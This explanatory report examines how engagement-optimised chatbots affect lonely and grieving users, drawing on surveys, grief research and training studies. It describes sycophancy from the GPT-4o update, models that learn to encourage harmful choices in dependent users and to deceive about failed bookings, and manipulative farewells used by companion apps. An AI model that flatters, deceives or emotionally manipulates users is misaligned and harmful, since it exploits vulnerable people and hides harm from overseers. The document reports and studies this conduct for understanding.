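# Engagement-optimised chatbots and the wellbeing of lonely and bereaved users

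## What are these chatbots, and what do loneliness and grief involve?

Engagement-optimised chatbots are conversational AI programs trained or designed in ways that raise engagement, meaning how long and how often people talk to them and whether they come back. Higher engagement may be the stated aim or a result of rewarding replies that people like. The programs answer at any hour and seldom disagree. Many lonely and grieving people now turn to them for company and comfort, and researchers, companies and lawmakers dispute whether this is good for them.

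*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes a respondent who describes living in isolation because of ill health and adds, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." Anthony, a 55-year-old laboratory technician in the American Northeast, turned to a chatbot after his cousin had a fatal heart attack in October 2024. He had already lost his mother, father and brother. A month after his cousin's death, according to the feature article *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, he spent $30 on Botify, a companion platform, and gave a chatbot there his cousin's personality, their shared memories and some images. Almost two years later he still talks to it, but he is thinking of cancelling his subscription because he feels he is outgrowing it.

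Both cases raise the question of whether a chatbot that people like returning to helps with the problem that brought them there, or mainly eases the feeling while the problem remains. The first user has too little human company, and Anthony has lost one particular person.

### Companions, assistants and griefbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) distinguishes companions from chatbots that answer questions or complete tasks. It says a companion has a persona, often a human-like avatar and a long-term memory, and is meant to build rapport over time.

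People use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks, including emotional support. A user who asks for help with a difficult letter may start talking about the person who will receive it, and nothing in the product marks the change. Some users turn the assistant into something close to a companion. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 19% of respondents had given their chatbot a name and 16% had customised its personality.

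A griefbot imitates a particular dead person, usually by drawing on texts, photographs and recordings the person left behind. The Cambridge researcher Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska says in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?* that such replicas "create an illusion that a dead person is still alive". Some firms sell dedicated griefbot services, but Anthony made his on an ordinary companion platform, so the difference between a griefbot and a companion depends partly on how someone uses it. A widow who tells ChatGPT about her husband is not using a griefbot, although she may want much the same relief.

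### How many people use them for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from 4% of adults to a third, mostly because researchers ask different questions of different groups. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI* (2026). One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of under-30s use them for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of people aged 65 and over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%.

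British figures are higher. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial. A third said they had gone to an AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Only 8% of the sample did so weekly and 4% daily, so most of these users were occasional. Among them, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a product made for companionship.

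The Elon survey, from May 2026, has the broadest definition. It classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a group that includes anyone who has used a chatbot for amusement, as 66% of them had. One in five of the whole group had used a chatbot when feeling lonely. That is about 5% of US adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

Use is more common among people in difficulty. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought help from it with their mental health, rising to almost half of those in severe psychological distress. These figures cover only people who already use AI, not the general public. *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry,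 nervous or stressed; a RAND survey a year earlier put the figure at 13.1%. Of those who ask, 63% have told no one. People who have an AI companion can also have close friends. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Slashdot, 2026).

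These figures count people who sought support, so they can be consistent with a low share of messages on personal topics. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Someone who sends an assistant fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a divorce adds very little to that share but still counts as a person who sought support.

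Figures on how many bereaved people use AI are poor. Empathy, which sells bereavement support and so has a commercial interest in the answer, surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults. It reports that nearly one in four of those who use AI had turned to it during bereavement, for practical guidance as well as comfort. Griefbots remain rare. Justin Harrison, who founded the griefbot firm You, Only Virtual, says in *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* that the firm's users number only in the thousands. Most people seem not to want a griefbot. CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age* describes a poll by the estate-planning company Willful in which 75% of Canadians did not want a chatbot to capture their partner's memories and personality after death.

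### Loneliness

Loneliness is the distress of having less social connection, or poorer connection, than one wants. Social isolation is an objective lack of contact, which can be measured by counting how many people share a household or how many friends someone sees in a week. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a British study of around 4,500 people who were either lonely or isolated, of whom only about 9% were both. Most were lonely but not isolated. Loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide, and in Britain and the United States the young are currently lonelier than the old.

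The most influential theory of what loneliness is for comes from John Cacioppo, a neuroscientist at the University of Chicago, who compared loneliness to hunger. Human ancestors depended on a group for food and protection, so an unpleasant feeling that drove a separated person back towards others would have helped that person survive. A later experiment by Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) gives the comparison some support. They kept 40 volunteers alone for ten hours on one day and without food for ten hours on another. After the isolation, a midbrain region responded to pictures of people socialising much as it responded to pictures of food after the fast.

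Loneliness can push people towards company but also make company feel risky, which in Cacioppo's account explains why the signal so often fails. Being outside the group was also dangerous, so in his view loneliness makes people watchful for social threat. For example, a lonely person notices a colleague's short answer, takes it for dislike and holds back at the next meeting. The colleague finds this cold and keeps a distance, which confirms the lonely person's suspicion.

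If the theory is right, extra contact alone should help chronically lonely people less than changing how they interpret other people. Christopher Masi, Cacioppo and colleagues found roughly this in a 2011 review of treatments. In randomised trials, therapies that addressed mistaken expectations of others reduced loneliness more than schemes that offered company or taught social skills. Only a few trials had tested such therapies, so the ranking is tentative.

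### Grief

For much of the twentieth century, many clinicians followed Freud in thinking that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the dead. Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged this in their 1996 collection *Continuing Bonds*. Most of the widows, bereaved parents and bereaved children in its studies had not detached themselves. They talked to the dead person, kept belongings, sensed a presence, or asked themselves what he or she would have advised. Many were living full lives. The editors concluded that the relationship changes form and need not end. Their claim that a lasting inner bond can be part of healthy grief does not rule out harmful bonds.

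Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, psychologists at Utrecht University, described grieving in their dual-process model of 1999. Bereaved people face strain from the loss itself, as when a widower weeps over photographs, and from carrying on with life, such as learning to cook, handling the taxes or making new friends. In the model, people cope by moving back and forth between the two, with periods of rest from both, and they run into trouble when they get stuck on one side. Anthony's conversations with the imitation of his cousin have some of each, since they cover the cousin's old blues band and Anthony's dating life. The model is easier to recognise than to test, because people move between the two from day to day and many studies question them only at intervals of months.

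Most people's grief softens with time. When it stays intense and disabling well beyond the usual course, clinicians may diagnose prolonged grief disorder. Its core symptom is persistent yearning for the dead person or preoccupation with them. The World Health Organization's manual requires at least six months since the death, and the American Psychiatric Association's requires twelve for adults. The American criteria also require at least three of eight further symptoms, which include disbelief, numbness and intense loneliness. Loneliness can therefore be part of the disorder, and a bereaved person may come to a chatbot both grieving and lonely.

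How someone died makes a large difference to the risk. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of about 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural ones such as accidents, suicide and violence. Both figures pool studies that relied largely on questionnaires, which tend to give higher rates than interviews with a clinician, so the gap between the figures is more reliable than either one alone.

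### How a chatbot learns from ratings

Today's chatbots start from a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can continue a sentence but is poor at conversation, so developers train it further, much of it on human ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, or a user presses thumbs-up. These immediate ratings are satisfaction signals.

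The developers use many such verdicts to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the standard version, the gap between two scores indicates how likely people are to prefer one reply to the other. A reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95%. The chatbot then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, without anyone having to write down what a good reply is.

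Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her friends have stopped calling. Two possible replies both sympathise, but one says that her friends sound thoughtless and the other asks when she last called them. If raters tend to prefer the first, the reward model will score replies like it more highly, and the chatbot will produce more of them. The raters judge the exchange in a minute or so and never learn whether she called her friends. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, while people use the resulting chatbots over long periods.

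### Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing are easy to confuse. Engagement is how much a person uses the chatbot, which the company can measure from its logs. Satisfaction is what the user thinks of a reply or conversation at the time. Wellbeing is how the person's life is going over weeks or months, which neither logs nor user ratings measure. For example, a user can be satisfied but barely engaged if they get good advice in two minutes and then go out to see a friend. A user who talks to the chatbot until three every morning is highly engaged, however this affects the rest of their day.

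Researchers measure wellbeing with questionnaires that do not mention chatbots. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five statements about whether, over the past two weeks, people have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and had a daily life full of interesting things. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, and a low score is a reason to check for depression. The usual measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people respond to statements such as "I have nobody to talk to", an example from Bennett. The eight-item version that Kirk and colleagues used does not use the word "lonely", which helps with people who would rather not admit to being lonely.

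Researchers have no equally settled measure of emotional dependence, which means needing a chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. In a 2025 trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI adapted a questionnaire about dependence on other people. People also feel sad when they part from a good friend, so a high score is hard to interpret without also measuring wellbeing.

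People can enjoy using a chatbot even as it harms their wellbeing. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week French experiment with 12,365 adults. Participants who had personal conversations with chatbots rated the conversations as enjoyable, but ended the month lonelier than those who had carried on as normal.

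## How do training and product design favour replies that keep people talking?

The best-documented ways of tuning a chatbot use information a developer can get within minutes, such as whether a user liked or answered a reply. One company selected replies that led to longer conversations. Another trained on users' approval, and users tend to prefer more agreeable replies. Companion apps also respond to goodbyes in ways that delay the user from leaving, although outsiders cannot tell whether anyone designed them to do so.

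### Selecting replies for conversation length

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest public account of how a chatbot was tuned for engagement. It describes work at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The paper is now dated, as its chatbot was GPT-J, a language model that was small even in 2023. The team had trained the model further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

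The team first chose to raise mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. The company cared more about retention, the share of users who still return a given number of days after their first conversation, but thirty-day retention takes thirty days to measure, whereas conversation length was available within hours.

Next the team needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers labelled replies by what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply gets a 1 if the user writes again and a 0 if not. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies, the first nine get a 1 and the last gets a 0. A stricter version gives a 0 to the last two replies, on the theory that interest may fade shortly before someone leaves.

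The researchers then trained a reward model on millions of these labels. For any candidate reply, it estimates the probability that the label will be 1:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h)

Here r is the reply, h is the conversation so far and y is the label. A score of 0.9 means about nine in ten users should write back.

In the last step, known as best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This left the chatbot itself unchanged, but the paper described it as a first step towards training the chatbot on the scores.

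A reply gets the same label, 0, whether it bored the user or helped so much that the user had no need to go on. Suppose a lonely man writes to a chatbot, and a quarter of the replies it might draft would lead him to stop chatting and ring a friend. Suppose the reward model always ranks those replies lowest because they tend to end conversations. Without the reward model, he would get such a reply one time in four. With best-of-4, he gets one only when all four drafts are of that kind, a chance of 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. With sixteen drafts, a setting that Chai also tried, the chance is less than one in four billion. A real reward model makes mistakes, so the actual drop would be smaller. Still, such replies could become rarer without anyone at the company deciding against them or noticing the change.

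Chai tested the method by randomly assigning live users to a chatbot with or without the reward model. Irvine and colleagues report that the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The best version kept 30.3% more users after thirty days than the chatbot without a reward model. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Choosing among sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but the team stayed with four because extra drafts took more money and time. One added second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

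Lengthening conversations and getting users to return are partly separate goals. In a thirty-day test, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Another model, which predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a new one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two labels raised retention by 30.3%. Use of the retry button roughly indicates whether users are satisfied with a reply, so people seem to have come back more for replies they were content with than for replies that drew out one more message. A company that wants users to return therefore has reason to train on approval as well as on conversation length.

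These were large randomised tests, so the engagement results are credible, although the company was reporting on its own product and the published paper has placeholders where a few figures should be. The paper includes no measure of loneliness or wellbeing. The researchers assumed that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves.

### Training on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT more helpful by updating GPT-4o, the model it then ran on, but the new replies pleased people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

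ChatGPT's training combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe with others for whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

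Training can come to favour flattery without anyone choosing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 70% of the weight and user approval the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though both replies' scores on each signal are unchanged. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

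OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on the same sort of evidence as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would do well in them.

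OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

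The episode is good evidence that a popular product can become more flattering while its maker's main indicators look fine. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate tests of each change. The company did say that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

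### How a slight preference can grow

People often like to hear that they are right, and even a mild preference for it can have a large effect through training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how this happens in training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the main result: to a first approximation, training makes endorsement of the user's view more common if, among the replies the model would have given before this training, those that endorse the view score higher on average than the others.

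The size of the change depends on how far the developer lets the model move. A common form of training rewards high scores but penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the simplest case, where every agreeing reply scores the same amount above every other reply, the ideal result of that training is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

Δ is the gap in score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2, and β is 0.1. The odds of agreeing then rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree with a mistaken user 30% of the time would now do so 76% of the time. These figures are invented, and real training rarely reaches the ideal result, but they show how a slight preference among raters could produce a chatbot that strongly favours agreeing.

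Researchers now dispute how strong the preference is in real data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human choices between chatbot replies. They work at Meta, which has its own chatbots. They used a language model to grade how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. In a collection of choices by paid crowdworkers, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in a collection of votes by ordinary users and only 1.5 points in one that drew on annotators from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims.

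This weakens the simple claim that raters teach chatbots to flatter, with an exception that matters for people who bring their troubles to a chatbot. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged wrong, the gap rose to 23.4 points among ordinary users' votes but was slightly negative in the five-country collection. A man who insists that his sister's silence proves she never loved him might therefore get a different answer depending on whose choices the developer had used. The study did not train any chatbot on these choices, so it does not show how much training would amplify them.

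Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that training can make a model more likely to agree with users inappropriately even without human ratings. Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's replies. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded validating users' views and penalised challenging them. The team then trained a small model using judges that followed these instructions. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the instructions stressed the value, and in 36.9% when they stressed its opposite. The difference was modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce one. When they picked values at random, stressing the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced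 it in others.

Giving a chatbot information about the user had a larger effect. In tests of 14 models, a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. AI companions often have this sort of information because they have long-term memory.

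### When only a few users reward bad advice

Average preferences can hide what happens to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, rewarded encouragement. The gameable users' background notes hinted that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot.

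When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. Treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group, so a model earns the most reward by telling the two groups apart. The result held even when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the model could pick up other cues.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change, as the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful replies. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in a travel-booking task it only changed the deception from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of the trip.

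The researchers built the link between dependence and bad feedback into their simulated users, and the models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment whether any chatbot on sale treats dependent people differently. It does show that a company that looked only at average ratings and general benchmarks could miss such behaviour, which would affect the users who relied on the chatbot most.

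### Training for warmth

Some sycophancy may come from the friendly manner itself, even when training uses no ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the number of conversations as 1,617, far fewer than the millions of examples that Chai used.

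The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

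Training of this kind can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of the tests. When the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained on those, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

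The researchers suspect that the models learn this from human writing, in which friendly people often avoid contradicting each other. If so, a developer who wants only a kinder tone may also get more agreement. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a death is likely to mention sadness, and the gap was widest for messages that did. But few of their questions will have an answer that a researcher can look up, and the experiment did not test whether warm models give worse advice about grief or friendship.

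### Replies to a goodbye

Companies can also design chatbots to keep users talking when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the chatbot can still respond.

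The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The share was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness companion, had no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion grabbing the user by the arm.

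To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The companion responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

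| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

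All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The largest effect came when the companion hinted that it had something more to say. The paper accurately describes this effect as up to 14 times more messages, but people sent almost no messages after the neutral reply, and the average participant who got the hint stayed about 80 seconds longer. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time, but curiosity did for the hint, and anger helped to explain the extra messages across all five tactics.

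Psychologists call this kind of anger reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. One participant answered the role-played restraint by asking, "Are you threatening me?" Another wrote on Reddit that the companion had become "suddenly possessive and clingy", and a third was reminded of an abusive former partner. But many people were polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant replied at least once more. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were courteous about it. One offered to come back after eight that evening. A company that counted only messages would record all of these people as more engaged.

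The hint was the most effective tactic and also the least risky for a company. In De Freitas's data, participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but this did not make them keener to quit the app or more inclined to warn others. Their ratings seem slightly at odds with his statement in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. If companies drop tactics only when users complain, they will probably keep using the hint.

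The participants were paid volunteers who had just met the companion, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has confided in one for a year. Guilt had no measurable effect on them. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) predicts that it will matter more for people who are attached to a companion, and leaves this for others to test. He reasons that a companion that seems distressed appeals to the user's wish to look after it, so leaving would mean abandoning something that seems to need them as well as giving up a source of comfort. The only evidence on familiarity so far is that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

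### Intention and disclosure

Nobody outside the companies knows where the manipulative farewells come from. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' makers wrote them into the companions' instructions, or whether they came from training for engagement or from other training. The cause could also be innocent. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and someone may have written some of them to be jealous. A model trained on fiction may also have learned that people in stories protest when a lover leaves.

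A company that optimises for engagement in one way does not necessarily do so in another. Chai published a method for lengthening conversations, yet it had the lowest share of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Flourish, the sixth app, used none in the tests, which shows that a companion app can let people leave, but the reason is unclear. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras when the researchers tested it. Either fact might explain the difference, and so might a single line in the app's instructions.

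Intentions are clearer for the other methods. Chai openly set out to lengthen conversations, although nothing in its paper suggests that it wanted to keep users from their friends. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT's answers and said the flattery was unintended. Both companies chose measures that favoured some replies they had never considered.

Companies' current practices are mostly unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in the 2025 version of their warmth study that commercial training practices "vary and remain opaque". To judge whether a chatbot has been optimised for engagement, an outsider would need to know which signals its maker rewards, how much weight each one gets, and which measures the maker uses to decide whether to release a new version. OpenAI listed patterns of use among the things it tracked in its A/B tests, but did not say whether it counted more use as better. A company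 that did, and kept whichever candidate model people used most, would be selecting whole models the way Chai selected single replies, even if no reward signal in training measured engagement.

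## Why do lonely and grieving people find such chatbots attractive?

Chatbots appeal to lonely and bereaved people partly because they can answer at any hour and have no commitments of their own. This would be true however developers trained or designed them. Chatbots also appeal because they readily agree with users, a tendency that developers can strengthen or weaken.

### A listener who is always free

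People often want comfort when nobody is free to give it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points to late nights, working hours and the time just after a quarrel with someone close whom they might otherwise have called. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes texting an AI at 2 a.m.: "It's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient."

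Friends get tired, and the person who needs them knows it. Some of the people interviewed about simulations of the dead in *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) were afraid of exhausting others. A chatbot doesn't get tired, and the user has no favour to return. A woman who has rung her sister four times this week can have a fifth conversation with a chatbot without feeling that she is asking even more of her sister.

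Most of this evidence comes from users' accounts and researchers' reasoning, and one experimental result qualifies it. Participants in the studies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when they could have had an AI's at once, according to British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*. Speed alone is therefore not enough to make people prefer a chatbot. But many lonely people, unlike these participants, cannot choose a human reply.

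### When mourners run out of listeners

Bereaved people often keep grieving after others have stopped offering sympathy. A 24-year-old woman told Li and Lan that when she talked to a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend answered, "What's done is done, you have to move forward." The bereavement scholar Kenneth Doka called grief that other people do not acknowledge or support "disenfranchised". People who want to keep a bond with the dead are especially likely to experience this, because a friend who thinks mourners should let go may take each new story about the dead person as a sign that the mourner is failing to do so.

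Misjudgement on both sides can make the silence worse. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) cites research in which people who needed support underestimated how willing others were to give it, and potential helpers underestimated how welcome it would be. A widow may stop mentioning her husband because she thinks her friends have heard enough, while they may avoid his name for fear of upsetting her. A chatbot will respond in much the same way however many times she tells it the same story.

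### Less fear of judgement

When you tell someone about a humiliation, they may think less of you. Raveendhran and Foulk tested whether people fear this less with an AI. In their first experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about it to a supporter described as either a colleague or an AI, and then everyone heard the same recorded words of comfort. Those who thought they had written to an AI reported less fear of judgement (an average of 3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxiety (3.19 against 3.73). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, gave similar results when the human supporter was a stranger on a hotline, so embarrassment in front of a colleague does not explain the difference.

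A more realistic test gave weaker results. Raveendhran and Foulk asked 448 people to describe a real unpleasant encounter and exchange one message with either a person or a chatbot. Those who wrote to the chatbot again feared judgement less, and people who feared judgement less tended to feel better. Yet the chatbot group ended up no less anxious, stressed or upset than the other group. They also used about as many words for anxiety, anger and sadness, so there was no sign that they opened up more. However, Raveendhran and Foulk cite earlier research in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive information to a virtual interviewer than to a human one. The difference may depend on what people are disclosing, since relief at a parent's death is harder for most people to admit than a row with a neighbour.

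### Feeling heard

Conversations with a chatbot appear to relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, which means feeling that someone has understood them, taken their feelings as valid and valued them. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to be friendly and caring made people feel more heard than a plain assistant did. Feeling heard statistically accounted for the fall in their loneliness.

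Chatbots are good at making people feel heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people. Recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from an AI, but Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt equally heard by either source when the messages were accurately labelled.

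In the Association for Psychological Science's article, Dartmouth College psychologist Mark Thornton attributes the chatbots' appeal to a kind of averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of a cow, individual errors cancel out and the average comes close to the truth. Language models learn from the writing of countless people consoling one another, and he thinks their replies similarly lose the clumsiness of any one person.

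Low expectations also add to chatbots' appeal. Raveendhran and Foulk had 499 people chat with the same chatbot about a bad encounter, but told some of them that it was a trained person at a support hotline. Beforehand, participants rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.8 out of 7 and humans' at 6.2. Afterwards, they rated the supporter's empathy against their expectations, on a scale where 50 meant "as expected". The average was 72 among those who knew they were talking to an AI and 65 among those who thought it was a person. Some of this pleasant surprise may wear off as people get used to chatbots.

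### What the AI label takes away

People value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies to their own emotional situations and labelled each reply as coming from a human or an AI. Participants found replies labelled human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They valued a reply less even if they only suspected that a person had used AI to help write it. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

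Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, thinks this is because sympathy carries information about the future. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she argues that human empathy changes what we expect of a relationship. A friend who sits up with you after a funeral gives you some reason to think she will be there next month. Effortless, automatic sympathy gives you much less reason to expect future support.

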